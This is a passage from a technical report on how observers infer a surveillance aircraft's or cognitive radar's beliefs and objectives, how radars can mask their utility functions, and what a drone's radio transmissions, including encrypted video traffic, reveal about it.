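The observer needs the right cost function, and a small mistake in it can distort every inferred belief. Suppose the platform in the camera example prioritises the farm and weights errors there twice as heavily. With the same beliefs as before, it would aim 1.3 km east and 6.7 km north of the crossroads. An observer who assumed equal weights would infer a belief of 0.67 in the farm instead of 0.5. The observer could try to estimate the cost function from the platform's choices, but it would then have to separate the effects of the cost function and the beliefs on the same actions.

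Convexity is also a strong requirement. It ensures that an action at which the slope of the cost is zero is the best one. Squared distance is convex, but the cost of a route around a hill is not, because passing on the left or the right may have a low cost while flying straight at the hill has a high one. Mattila and colleagues also assume that nothing limits the action. If the aircraft is already turning as tightly as it can, many different beliefs would produce the same turn.

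The method assumes that the aircraft minimises only the expected cost of the next moment. An aircraft that plans several steps ahead may accept a higher cost now for a better view later, and an observer using the method would mistake that choice for a sign of a different belief. A learned policy may not minimise any simple cost. An aircraft watching several vehicles, or keeping clear of another aircraft, also reacts to things the observer has left out of the model.

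A real sensor's error rates change with range, light and weather. The count in the fourth step would mix these conditions unless the observer recorded them and kept separate totals, which would require observing more reactions. A turn or a change of height may be easier to see accurately than the aim of a camera inside a housing.

Most of the work also assumes that the platform does not suspect it is being observed. Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy assume for simplicity that the platform knows how the target tends to move and does not react to being probed. Singh likewise assumes that the tracker is unaware of the observer and does not try to hide its actions.

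The evidence for inverse filtering comes mainly from simulations in which the researchers chose both the platform's software and the observer's model of it. None of the experiments described here involved a real aircraft. Singh's review mentions one practical application, in which researchers diagnosed faults in an automatic sleep tracker.

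## Inferring a radar's objectives from how it adapts

Inverse filtering works only if the observer knows the platform's objective. An observer who doesn't know it can try to estimate the platform's utility function from its choices, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers have studied this in sensors mainly with cognitive radar, which changes its waveform (the shape of its pulses), beam or dwell time (how long it points at each target) in response to what it senses.

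These changes expose the radar's priorities because its power and time are limited, so it has to give up accuracy in one measurement to gain it in another. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues, 2019) gives formulas for this trade-off for several waveforms. With a bell-shaped pulse of constant frequency, doubling the pulse length quadruples the error variance in distance and cuts the error variance in speed to a quarter. An observer who sees the pulses lengthen when a target starts to swerve learns that the radar now gives more priority to measuring speed.

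Krishnamurthy treats knowing a radar's utility function as deeper knowledge than knowing its sensor's accuracy. An opponent could use the utility function to work out how to jam the radar.

### Manoeuvres as prices

The method comes from revealed preference, an approach economists have studied since the 1930s for inferring a shopper's preferences from what they buy at different prices. In the radar version, the target's manoeuvres set the prices and the radar's measurements are the purchases. As with inverse filtering, the observer controls the target, and the radar belongs to the platform.

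Time is divided into periods long enough for the radar's tracking filter to settle. In period k, the target's probe α_k lists how erratically it moves in each component of its motion. The radar's response β_k lists how precisely it measures each component. The radar is a utility maximiser if there is a utility function U, increasing in every component, such that each response

maximises U(β) subject to α_k · β ≤ 1,

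where α_k · β is the total cost, the sum of each price times the amount bought. Setting the budget to 1 loses nothing, because the observer can rescale the prices.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also apply the idea to a radar that divides its time among several targets. The response is the share of time each target gets. The price of a target is how precisely the tracker expects to know its position before the next measurement, so a poorly known target has a lower price. Measuring the response requires every target to carry a receiver that can detect when the beam is on it.

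### Afriat's theorem

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that an observer can test for utility maximisation without guessing the form of the utility function. For a finite set of probes and responses, his theorem shows that these three statements are equivalent:

- Some increasing utility function explains every response.
- There are numbers φ_k and positive numbers λ_k such that φ_s − φ_k ≤ λ_k α_k · (β_s − β_k) for every pair of periods s and k.
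- The responses satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, which rules out contradictory cycles of choices.

In the inequalities, φ_k is the utility of response k, and λ_k is the extra utility that a slightly larger budget would have given. If the radar chose one response when another was within its budget, the first must have at least as much utility as the second. The observer can link such comparisons into a chain, and GARP is violated if the radar chose the last response in the chain when the first would have used strictly less of the budget than the last did.

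Suppose the target presents two probes, (1, 0.5) and then (0.5, 1). The table gives the costs for two radars.

| Radar | Response | Cost at probe (1, 0.5) | Cost at probe (0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | (0.2, 1.6), chosen at the first probe | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| X | (1.6, 0.2), chosen at the second probe | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Y | (0.8, 0.4), chosen at the first probe | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Y | (0.4, 0.8), chosen at the second probe | 0.8 | 1.0 |

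Radar X passes because each response was over budget when the radar chose the other, so its choices don't conflict. Radar Y fails because each response was within budget, with some to spare, when the radar chose the other, so it would have to prefer each response to the other. The inequalities also rule out Radar Y, since they require both φ₂ < φ₁ and φ₁ < φ₂.

With 50 probes there are about 2,500 inequalities in 100 unknowns, a small problem for standard linear programming software.

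### Why the result is a set of utilities

Each solution of the inequalities gives a utility function that explains the data:

U(β) = the smallest, over all k, of φ_k + λ_k α_k · (β − β_k).

For radar X, setting both φs to 0 and both λs to 1 is one solution. But the smooth function β(1)^(2/3) + β(2)^(2/3), where β(1) and β(2) are the two components of the response, explains the same choices exactly, and so do many others. Some of this ambiguity comes from having few observations. The rest would remain with any number of observations, because choices reveal only which responses the radar prefers. Squaring a positive utility function, or transforming it in any other way that keeps the order, leaves those preferences unchanged.

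The observer can still make predictions by finding which responses to a new probe would keep the whole record consistent with GARP. Suppose the new probe for radar X is (0.55, 0.55). Both earlier responses would come to 0.99 under this probe, which is within the radar's limit, so the radar must choose a response it prefers to both. That response must have been over the limit before, which rules out only responses with a tenth or less of the total precision in one component. Two probes reveal very little, and the observer needs many more to make a useful prediction.

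An observer who wants a single utility function can pick one near the middle of the feasible set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* lists several ways to define the middle. It also contrasts the approach with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes a utility function exists and estimates it from an agent's optimal policy in an MDP.

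### Whether the budget is right

The test requires the observer to know the radar's budget constraint. Krishnamurthy and colleagues justify the linear budget by arguing that α · β resembles a signal-to-noise ratio, which the radar's resources limit. They show that the budget implies some upper limit on the tracker's precision. The 2025 monograph calls the budget and the precision limit equivalent, which is not true in general.

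Suppose a target drifts in one dimension by random steps, and the radar is set to keep the variance of its predicted position at 4. If the steps have a variance of 1, the Kalman filter equations require a measurement precision of 0.083. If the variance rises to 3, they require 0.75, nine times as much. Under the linear budget, the maximum precision would instead fall to a third of its earlier value. A radar that holds its tracking error steady therefore measures a more erratic target more precisely, the opposite of its response under the linear budget.

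Krishnamurthy and colleagues also offer a nonlinear budget that fits such a radar better. In this model, the radar minimises its effort while keeping its largest tracking error below a limit. An observer can test for this behaviour using a generalised form of Afriat's theorem. Several limits can be combined into one, which matters for beam allocation because the shares of time cannot add up to more than 100%. The observer still has to know the limits.

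A related difficulty is that, under the waveform formulas, a radar that changes only the length of a bell-shaped pulse keeps the product of its two precisions fixed. It would also have to vary its power to choose freely within the budget.

### Testing noisy observations

If the observer measures the responses with errors, even a perfect utility maximiser may fail Afriat's test. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore measure how far the inequalities would have to be loosened. They find the smallest T for which

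φ_s − φ_k ≤ λ_k [α_k · (measured β_s − measured β_k) + T]

has a solution for every pair. For any fixed T this is a linear program, so a simple search over T finds the answer.

The observer then compares T with M, the most that noise alone could account for. M is the largest value of α_k · (ε_k − ε_s) over all pairs, where ε is the measurement error. The observer simulates M many times and rejects utility maximisation if T exceeds, say, the 95th percentile of the simulated values. If the radar is a utility maximiser, loosening the inequalities by M is always enough to satisfy them, so T cannot exceed M and the test wrongly rejects at most 5 per cent of the time.

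For radar Y, exact measurements give T = 0.2. With two probes and Gaussian noise, that value is significant at the 5 per cent level only if the typical error in each component is below about 0.065. The 2025 monograph states that a radar is a utility maximiser exactly when T is no larger than M. Every utility maximiser does meet this condition, but a radar that is not one can also meet it, because noise can hide a real violation.

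### Choosing the probes

A radar that follows no utility function can also pass by luck. Suppose it responds to each probe with a random point on its budget line. With the probes (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), it violates GARP only if each response falls in the third of its line that the other budget covers. It therefore passes eight times in nine, even if the observer's measurements are exact.

A different pair of probes can reduce these missed detections. With (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), the random radar passes about 78 per cent of the time instead of 89. But the violations can't exceed 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the original pair, so they are harder to detect in noise. If one probe is a multiple of the other, such as (1, 0.5) and (2, 1), the budget lines never cross and every radar passes.

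Krishnamurthy and colleagues propose searching for good probes by trial and error while keeping the limit on false rejections. The observer shifts every element of every probe up or down at random and estimates how often the test fails to detect a radar that is not a utility maximiser. It then repeats the estimate with all the shifts reversed, and moves the probes in whichever direction gave fewer misses. Each adjustment needs only these two estimates, however many probes there are, and the search converges to a local optimum.

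Doing this against a real radar would be slow. If each estimate used 100 batches of 50 probes, a single adjustment would take 10,000 manoeuvres and responses. The estimate must also come from responses that would fail the test without noise, and the observer never sees those. The observer would probably have to design the probes in simulation, using a model of how a radar that isn't maximising utility behaves.

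### Masking the utility

*How Can a Cognitive Radar Mask Its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2021) describes a radar that hides its utility function by deliberately departing a little from its best responses. Its true utility function then only just satisfies Afriat's inequalities, so an observer who picks a utility function from the middle of the feasible set will pick a wrong one.

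The method relies on a margin, which is how far the true utility function is from breaking the inequalities. In the version in Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, the radar chooses a masking level η between 0 and 1. It then finds the affordable responses that minimise

the sum over all probes of U(best response) − U(chosen response),

subject to the new margin being at most 1 − η times the original one. At η = 0 nothing changes, and at η = 1 the margin disappears. (One remark in the paper describes the scale the wrong way round.) The problem can have several local optima, so standard software may not find the best solution.

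Suppose radar X has the smooth utility function given earlier and moves its two responses towards each other. The example is symmetrical, so the margin is proportional to how far each response exceeded the budget when the radar chose the other.

| Masking | Response to (1, 0.5) | Response to (0.5, 1) | Amount over budget | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.20, 1.60) | (1.60, 0.20) | 0.70 | none |
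| Half | (0.43, 1.13) | (1.13, 0.43) | 0.35 | 2.9% |
| Full | (0.67, 0.67) | (0.67, 0.67) | 0 | 10.7% |

Halving the margin reduces the radar's performance about a quarter as much as removing it does. With full masking, the radar gives the same response to both probes, so it loses everything it gained by adapting.

A fully masked radar in this example still passes Afriat's test, because two identical responses cannot contradict each other. The 2025 monograph correctly describes the true utility function as on the edge of the feasible set but still in it, whereas the 2022 paper says that no utility function would explain the responses. This kind of masking hides which utility function the radar has, but not that it has one.

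### The simulated cost of masking

The 2021 simulations used 50 random probes with two components, and the 2022 ones used probes with four. In both, the radar lost more performance as masking increased. Pattanayak and colleagues conclude that small departures largely hide the radar's strategy. But their measure of concealment is the margin, which the radar itself sets. They did not simulate an observer who estimates a utility function and tries to predict the radar's next response, so the results don't show how much masking would worsen those predictions.

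The definition of the margin also affects how to read these results. The text defines it as the smallest change that would make the true utility function fail, but the printed formula gives the change needed to bring every inequality to its limit. The two definitions agree in the two-probe example. With 50 random probes, some pair is likely to be nearly identical, which would make the smallest change close to zero even before the radar masks anything.

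The simulations also compared utility functions, and one that adds the squares of the precisions needed a departure about ten times smaller than the alternative for the same masking. This comparison is weak evidence, because the 2022 method requires a concave utility function (one with diminishing returns), and a sum of squares has increasing returns. A radar with that utility would put all its effort into the component whose precision is easiest to increase.

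When observations are noisy, the radar minimises its lost utility minus a weight times the probability that its true utility function fails the observer's test. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Meta-Cognition*, simulated 20 probes with three components. The table gives their results for observers who accept false rejection rates of 5 and 20 per cent.

| Weight on concealment | Chance that the true utility fails, 5% test | Utility lost, 5% test | Chance that the true utility fails, 20% test | Utility lost, 20% test |
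|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.008 | 0.49 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.043 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.077 | 0.83 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.4 |

At a weight of 1,000, the true utility function fails the 5 per cent test 68 per cent of the time, and the radar loses 0.043 in utility. An unmasked radar would have a utility of roughly 1.2 per probe in this set-up, or about 23 in total. The loss therefore looks small, at about 0.2 per cent if 0.043 is a total, as the formula implies, or closer to 4 per cent if it is an average per probe.

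However, the observer in this simulation could hardly see what the radar was doing, because the noise in each component had a standard deviation of about 0.45 while the unmasked responses averaged less than 0.2. The search also did not always find the best solution. For the 5 per cent test, a weight of 100,000 gave both better concealment and a smaller loss than a weight of 10,000.

The observer's test passes if any utility function fits, and another may fit when the true one doesn't. If the masked responses are consistent with some utility function, the observer wrongly rejects utility maximisation at most 5 per cent of the time. So the 68 per cent is also not the chance that the observer decides the radar has no utility function, although *Meta-Cognition* interprets it that way.

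A real radar would also lack information that the simulated one has. The simulated radar sees the whole batch of probes before it chooses any response, whereas a real one has to respond to each manoeuvre as it happens. In the noisy case, the simulated radar is also given the accuracy of the observer's receiver. The 2022 work extends the method to other estimation algorithms, but the radar needs to be told which one the observer uses. A real radar would also need some sign that it is being probed before it could use the method.

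### If the observer expects masking

Pattanayak and colleagues assume that the observer does not know about the masking. If the observer does know, partial masking fails in the two-probe example. An observer that has learned that the radar always halves its margin can take responses that were 0.35 over budget, double that margin to 0.70, and recover the original responses of (0.2, 1.6) and (1.6, 0.2). The masking then hides nothing, but still reduces the radar's utility by 2.9 per cent.

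Full masking works better against an observer who knows the method. The response (0.67, 0.67) is the best fixed response for a wide range of utility functions, including ones that moderately favour one component, so the observer can't tell which of these functions the radar has. In much the same way, an observer can't tell which of two destinations an aircraft is heading for while it flies along the midline between them. However, a fully masked radar stops adapting to these probes. A radar could also vary its masking level at random, but none of the masking papers tests this.

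Game theory is the natural way to study two sides that anticipate each other. The 2022 paper suggests a game in which the observer chooses its probes first and the radar responds, but leaves it for later work because the game may not have a single stable solution in which neither side randomises.

*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) analyses a more general game of this kind. Two players have completely opposed objectives, but only one knows what they are. The other has to infer them while acting on what it has learned so far, and the informed player takes this into account. Zhang and colleagues find the informed player's best strategy by breaking the game into a sequence of single-stage games, and derive the other player's strategy from a related "dual" game. Nobody has yet applied this to a masked radar, and the objectives in a real conflict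 may not be completely opposed.

### Near-rational radars and teams

If a radar deliberately fails Afriat's test, an observer can still measure how close its choices come to being rational, using methods economists developed for shoppers who make occasional mistakes. The 2025 monograph describes three such measures. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest fraction of the data that satisfies GARP, which is 0.5 for radar Y. The Varian index measures how much the observer would have to shrink the radar's budgets, on average, to remove the contradictions. For radar Y it is 0.9, because shrinking one of the two budgets by a fifth is enough. The minimal cost index measures the cost of the comparisons that the observer would have to ignore.

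All three are hard to compute for large data sets. But an observer who uses them can tolerate small departures and still estimate a utility function from the remaining data, so a radar that narrowly fails the strict test may gain little.

The observer can also change its model of what the radar is optimising. For example, the monograph considers a radar that decides how carefully to look by weighing the value of better information against the resources needed to get it, and a team of radars that divides its power to maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities. An observer who knows the team's total power and a lower limit on each member's share can test for this coordination and estimate the individual utility functions. The monograph suggests the same approach would work for groups of drones.

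More flexible models are harder to refute. According to the monograph, if the observer allows for any kind of game between the radars, almost any behaviour may fit the model. Masking designed against one model may also not work against another, because the true utility function may be at the edge of one model's feasible set and near the middle of the other's.

### Long observation

More probes shrink the feasible set. The monograph cites a result that an infinite record of choices leaves only one possible order of preference, provided the utility function doesn't change too abruptly. The radar can then no longer hide its preferences by keeping its utility function near the edge of the set while the observer picks one from the middle.

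The masking method works on a fixed batch, so if the radar's true utility function only just fits 50 responses, it may no longer fit after the next few, and the observer would then rule it out. But if the radar always masks in the same way, the observer can still learn and predict the masked behaviour. Hiding the utility function protects the radar only if the radar later stops masking, for instance when performance matters most to the mission.

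An observer can also reduce noise by presenting the same probe repeatedly and averaging the responses. With 100 repetitions, the typical error falls to a tenth, provided that the errors are independent and the radar's priorities stay the same. In the *Meta-Cognition* simulation, that would reduce the error from 0.45 to 0.045, well below the size of the responses. A radar that had chosen its masking for the noisier observer would then be relying on noise that averaging had mostly removed.

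## What radio transmissions reveal, and how to reveal less

Even if an aircraft flies an ambiguous route and conceals its radar's priorities, its radio transmissions can still reveal information. An observer with a receiver may learn that a transmission exists, where it comes from, how its timing and volume vary, and what it contains. Encryption protects only the content.

| Layer | What an observer can learn | Main protections |
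|---|---|---|
| Existence | That something is transmitting within range | Low power, directional antennas, silence |
| Origin | The position of the aircraft or its ground station | The same |
| Traffic pattern | When the aircraft reports, and how much it sends | Padding, fixed schedules |
| Content | Video, measurements, commands, identity | Encryption |

Some of these protections conflict. Padding hides the traffic pattern by transmitting more, which makes the aircraft easier to find.

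### Video and identity in the clear

In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had used $26 software to capture live video from American Predator drones. The drones sent the video over an unprotected communications link, according to the story as excerpted in Small Wars Journal's *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (2009). American forces had found the recordings a year earlier on a captured militant's laptop, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*. Officials saw no evidence that the militants could control the aircraft. But a live feed shows opponents what the aircraft is watching, so anyone who recognises their own house in it knows they have been found. Adding encryption to the decade-old system meant upgrading several of its components, according to AFP's *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009).

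*Game of Drones* (Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues, 2018) cites the Israeli military's confirmation that 12 soldiers died in 1997 because Hezbollah had intercepted unencrypted transmissions from an Israeli surveillance drone. The transmissions gave Hezbollah advance knowledge of a commando raid in Lebanon.

Interception continues in Ukraine. *Tiny Ukrainian receiver intercepts Russian drone feeds in real time* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a pocket-sized device that, according to its makers, shows Ukrainian operators live video from Russian drones. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops D·Vision SDR RF Analyzer That Intercepts Drone Video* (2026) describes a portable analyser that scans for drone signals and displays their video. Changing the signal format can defeat such equipment, but without encryption it protects the video only until the other side builds a new receiver. Russia is moving its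 Molniya strike drones to digital video, which Ukraine's analogue detectors will miss (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia is switching its cheap Molniya strike drones to digital video*).

Encryption on a small aircraft adds delay, increases processor load and power consumption, and may require heavier hardware, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026). These drawbacks are modest compared with those of hiding the other layers.

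An aircraft that encrypts its video can still broadcast its identity. The manufacturer DJI builds a tracking signal called DroneID into its drones so that authorities can locate them and their pilots. DJI says that it encrypts its video and control links, and it had twice told journalists that DroneID was encrypted too. Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues (2023), in *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID*, worked out the signal's format and found that it was not encrypted. The drones they examined sent a DroneID packet every 640 milliseconds, and one packet was enough to locate both the drone and the pilot.

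Suppose the observer knows only that the pilot is within 15 kilometres, roughly the maximum range of the drones' radio link. If a packet then gives the pilot's position to within 10 metres, the area in which the pilot could be shrinks by a factor of about 2.25 million, which means that one packet has leaked about 21 bits.

Schiller and colleagues' prototype receiver worked only within about 10 metres and decoded about 37 per cent of the expected packets, or roughly one every two seconds. They had not tried to optimise its range, and DJI sold authorities a purpose-built receiver. *Drone Security* therefore shows that the broadcast was readable, but not how far away an improvised receiver could read it. *Dim and Small Target Detection for Drone Broadcast Frames* (2025) addresses how to pick fainter broadcasts out from video, control signals and noise.

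Schiller and colleagues were also able to make a drone broadcast a false position for its pilot, so an observer can't fully trust the signal. Few purpose-built military aircraft would transmit this signal, but armed forces also fly consumer drones.

### Finding the transmitter

An observer who cannot read a signal can still measure the direction it comes from. Two receivers placed apart give two bearings, which cross at the transmitter. At 20 kilometres, a bearing error of 1 degree shifts the estimate sideways by about 350 metres. That is too coarse to aim a weapon but good enough to tell which valley the aircraft is in. Repeated bearings also provide the noisy positions that the intent filters described earlier take as input.

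Locating the ground station may be more valuable to an opponent than locating the aircraft. A cadet quoted in *West Point Cadets Research Encrypting, Decoding Drone Feeds* (West Point Association of Graduates) warns that an opponent could follow an intercepted feed back to the command post. The cadets propose scrambling the analogue video. This hides the picture, but an opponent could still find the direction of any signal the command post sends.

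The form of the signal can also reveal the type of aircraft and what it is doing. *A Transformer-Based Conditional GAN with Multiple Instance Learning for UAV Signal Detection* (2025) uses recordings of three consumer drones in modes that include hovering, flying and recording video. *Machine Learning-Based Delay-Aware UAV Detection and Operation Mode Identification* (2019) addressed the same problem using encrypted Wi-Fi traffic. Both require the observer to have recordings of the same drone model, which are easy to get for a consumer drone and much harder to get for a military one.

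Detection is less certain than these classifiers may suggest. *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection* (2026) examines one kind of error, in which a receiver picks up only a remote control but reports an active drone link. The tests used three consumer drones in a building with working Wi-Fi, with receivers 1.5 to 2.5 metres from the equipment. Even at that range, the link to a DJI Phantom 3 was harder to distinguish in the band where its controller and phone were already using Wi-Fi. At realistic distances, the signals would be weaker and more signals would compete with them.

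### How encrypted video leaks

To compress video, an encoder sends a complete picture from time to time and, in between, only the differences from neighbouring pictures. It therefore sends more data when the scene changes. Encryption leaves the length of the data almost unchanged, so anyone who can measure packet sizes can tell when the picture changed.

Nassi and colleagues measured this effect using a DJI Mavic that sent encrypted video over Wi-Fi. They pointed its camera at a rectangle flickering on a laptop screen and recorded the traffic on a second laptop that had no access to the network.

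| Share of the picture that flickered | Traffic (kilobytes per second) |
|---|---|
| None | 120 |
| 2.5% | 135 |
| 10% | 170 |
| 25% | 230 |
| 50% | 260 |
| 100% | 320 |

Changes covering less than 2.5 per cent of the picture could not be distinguished from the background variation in traffic. The rectangle's position and colour made no difference, but dividing the same area into 32 scattered pieces raised the traffic by 36 per cent. Encoders work on small blocks of the picture, and scattered pieces touch more blocks.

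The research aimed to expose spying drones. A drone hovering outside a block of flats may be filming its owner or a neighbour's window, and its position alone doesn't show which. Nassi and colleagues made the possible target flicker in a known pattern and looked for that pattern in the drone's encrypted traffic. In this report's terms, the person on the ground is an active observer, and the secret is where the camera is pointing.

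They tried this outdoors with the same drone. For a house, they covered a window with film that switches between clear and white. The film flickered for two seconds for each one in the binary pattern and stayed unchanged for two seconds for each zero. Traffic rose from 300–350 kilobytes per second to 450–570 during the ones. For a person, they put a strip of lights on a shirt and used five seconds per digit. Traffic rose from about 20 kilobytes per second to between 60 and 80.

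To estimate false alarms, they filmed the house for 20 minutes with no flickering, then a neighbour's house for 20 minutes, and counted how often the pattern appeared by chance. The last column below gives the rate for a series of coin tosses.

| Length of pattern | Same house, no flickering | Neighbour's house | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds (1 digit) | 48.0% | 53.5% | 50.0% |
| 6 seconds (3 digits) | 20.2% | 20.0% | 12.5% |
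| 8 seconds (4 digits) | 15.4% | 14.5% | 6.3% |
| 10 seconds (5 digits) | 2.7% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| 16 seconds (8 digits) | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Nassi and colleagues conclude that ten seconds is enough. The sharp improvement at that point probably comes from the pattern they chose, which began with four ones and then a zero. Traffic tends to stay high or low for several seconds, so a run of ones often occurs by accident. The shirt's pattern alternated from the start, and its false-alarm rate was already down to about 7 per cent after two digits, which took ten seconds. The method also needs four seconds of undisturbed traffic beforehand for comparison.

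The experiment gives no detection rate, which is how often the method recognises a drone that is filming the target. The test requires every digit to match, so a longer pattern reduces false alarms but causes more misses. If the observer read each digit correctly 95 per cent of the time, it would recognise a five-digit pattern on 77 per cent of attempts but the full 22-digit pattern on only 32 per cent.

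An aircraft on a surveillance mission would be harder to attack this way than the Mavic. A window of 3 square metres fills only 0.3 per cent of a picture that covers 40 by 22.5 metres, far below the 2.5 per cent at which changes became visible. A moving camera also changes most of the picture constantly, although encoders can describe a steady shift compactly. The method also needs packet lengths, which Wi-Fi exposes to any nearby laptop. DJI has since moved to its own radio protocol, for which Schiller and colleagues knew of no openly available receiver in 2023. Operators have most to hide when an aircraft hovers or circles slowly with its camera zoomed in on one place, and that is also when the leak is most serious.

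Packet sizes can reveal where an object is, even when the video is encrypted. In *Tracking without Seeing*, Yetim, Dong and colleagues (2026) used the encrypted traffic of four cameras to follow a vehicle with an error of 2.33 metres, about half the length of the smallest vehicle in their tests (4.61 metres). Their software, GraySense, first groups packets into video frames, which is difficult if the network delays some of them. It then estimates the vehicle's position from the frame sizes. A vehicle takes up more of the picture when it is near the camera, so its movement produces larger frames. One camera's traffic is consistent with many positions, but adding cameras with different views narrows them down.

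Yetim and colleagues tested this on simulated video and an emulated network. The cameras were identical, stayed fixed between training and testing, and saw at most one moving object against a largely static background. A drone's camera would break at least two of these conditions. An opponent would usually already know where its own vehicles were, so it would gain more by checking which camera's traffic rises and falls as they move.

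### Padding

If the aircraft sends the same amount of data every second, packet sizes reveal nothing about the scene. For video that averages 2 Mbit/s and peaks at 6 Mbit/s, the aircraft must pad the stream with dummy data to a constant 6 Mbit/s, which triples the traffic. A 12 Mbit/s channel could carry up to six such streams unpadded, if their peaks did not coincide, but only two padded ones.

Nassi and colleagues mention two ways to keep the video's data rate constant. The drone can send every picture in full at low quality, or it can compress as usual and add dummy packets that the receiver discards. They warn that calculating how much dummy data to add would delay the video, which matters if a pilot is steering by it. A third option is to hold the rate at 2 Mbit/s by lowering picture quality when the scene is busy, which adds no traffic but makes the picture worst when something is happening.

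Partial padding adds less traffic than full padding. If the aircraft rounds its rate up to either 3 or 6 Mbit/s, and needs the higher rate a tenth of the time, traffic averages 3.3 Mbit/s. That is 65 per cent more than without padding, compared with 200 per cent more for full padding. A passive observer learns at most 0.47 bits per second, the entropy of a choice with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. But an active observer can try to push the video rate past the threshold. If a flickering window raises it above 3 Mbit/s, the transmitted rate rises to 6 Mbit/s and the observer learns what the padding was supposed to conceal.

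Even complete padding doesn't hide when the stream starts and ends. If the stream starts when the aircraft reaches its target, the start time can reveal the arrival, so the padding has to cover the approach as well.

### Sending less

An aircraft that sends fewer messages gives an observer fewer chances to detect and locate it, but each message may then reveal more. For example, suppose an aircraft checks a site once a minute, has a 10 per cent chance of finding something each time, and transmits only if it does. Even if the messages are encrypted, their timing reveals the result of every check, which leaks 0.47 bits per minute. Transmitting every minute would remove this leakage but require ten times as many messages.

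Random dummy messages are a compromise. If the aircraft also transmits in a third of the minutes when it has found nothing, only one message in four is real. The leakage falls to about 0.14 bits per minute, with four times as many messages as before instead of ten. A fixed schedule leaks less through timing but delays urgent reports. With one slot every ten minutes, a report waits five minutes on average. Encrypted messages preceded American drone flights over Vietnam, and hiding that pattern would have required sending similar messages on days without a mission.

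Onboard processing can reduce the traffic much further. A minute of 2 Mbit/s video contains 120 million bits, while a 100-byte report of what the software found contains 800. To produce that report, the aircraft needs a more powerful computer, which adds weight, uses more power and generates more heat. Without the video, nobody on the ground can check the software's conclusions. The aircraft also has to carry the trained model, which an opponent may recover from a wreck.

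Directional antennas concentrate the signal on the intended receiver. If an antenna sends a hundredth as much power towards an observer, the observer can detect the signal from only a tenth as far away, because received power falls with the square of distance. Each end must know where the other is and keep its antenna pointed there as the aircraft turns. Directional antennas don't reduce the detection range for an observer inside the beam.

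Some operators have replaced the radio link with an optical fibre that the drone trails behind it. They usually do this to prevent jamming, but it also leaves no signal to intercept. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-linked drones now make up 70 per cent of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The fibre limits the drone's range and may leave a trail on the ground.

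Complete radio silence protects all four layers. An autonomous aircraft can manage without a pilot's commands, but its operator can't redirect it or learn what it has found until it returns. If it doesn't return, the operator loses everything it collected. Silence can also reveal information if it breaks a pattern. An aircraft that transmits throughout the outward flight and stops just before the target reveals roughly where the target is.

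### The square-root law

Covert communication aims to hide the fact that a message is being sent, whereas ordinary secure communication protects the message itself (*First- and Second-Order Bounds for Covert Communication Over AWGN Channels*, 2023). Researchers measure concealment by adding the watcher's false-alarm rate and missed-transmission rate. The total is 1 for a watcher who guesses at random, so the sender tries to keep it close to 1.

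The central result is the square-root law, which *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) established for channels with Gaussian noise. A channel use is one opportunity to send a number. In n channel uses, a sender can deliver on the order of √n bits while keeping the watcher's total error as close to 1 as the sender chooses. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, eventually either the watcher detects the transmission or the receiver cannot decode it.

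The reason is that, for a weak signal, the data sent per channel use is proportional to the power, while the watcher's evidence per channel use is proportional to the square of the power. If the sender halves its power and uses the channel four times as often, the total evidence stays the same (4 × ¼) but the total data doubles (4 × ½).

The same arithmetic applies to a watcher who adds up the received energy. If noise averages 1 unit per channel use, its total over 10,000 uses is about 10,000, give or take 141. A sender who adds 14 units in all, a tenth of that random variation, leaves the watcher with a total error of about 0.96. A receiver with the same noise can then get at most about 10 bits. Over a million uses, a hundred times as many, the random variation is 1,414 units, so the sender can add 141 and the limit rises tenfold, to about 102 bits.

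At a million uses per second, an hour of transmission could carry about 6,100 bits at this level of concealment. That is enough for several position reports, but only 3 milliseconds of the 2 Mbit/s video. A second hour would raise the total by just 41 per cent, and the average rate falls towards zero as the transmission gets longer.

These limits are also optimistic for short messages. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) points out that a code of finite length carries less data for a given risk of decoding errors. If the receiver may misread one message in a hundred, the usual correction for code length removes more than a third of the 102 bits and almost all of the 10.

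Sender and receiver normally need to share a secret beforehand, such as the key to a random-looking code, so that the receiver can find a signal that the watcher can't. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) notes that they don't need a shared secret if the receiver's channel is better than the watcher's. A directional antenna helps create this advantage. If the ground station receives the signal 100 times more strongly than the watcher does, the hourly limit rises from 6,100 bits to about 610,000, or one compressed photograph. The total still grows only with the square root of time.

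### When the law can be beaten

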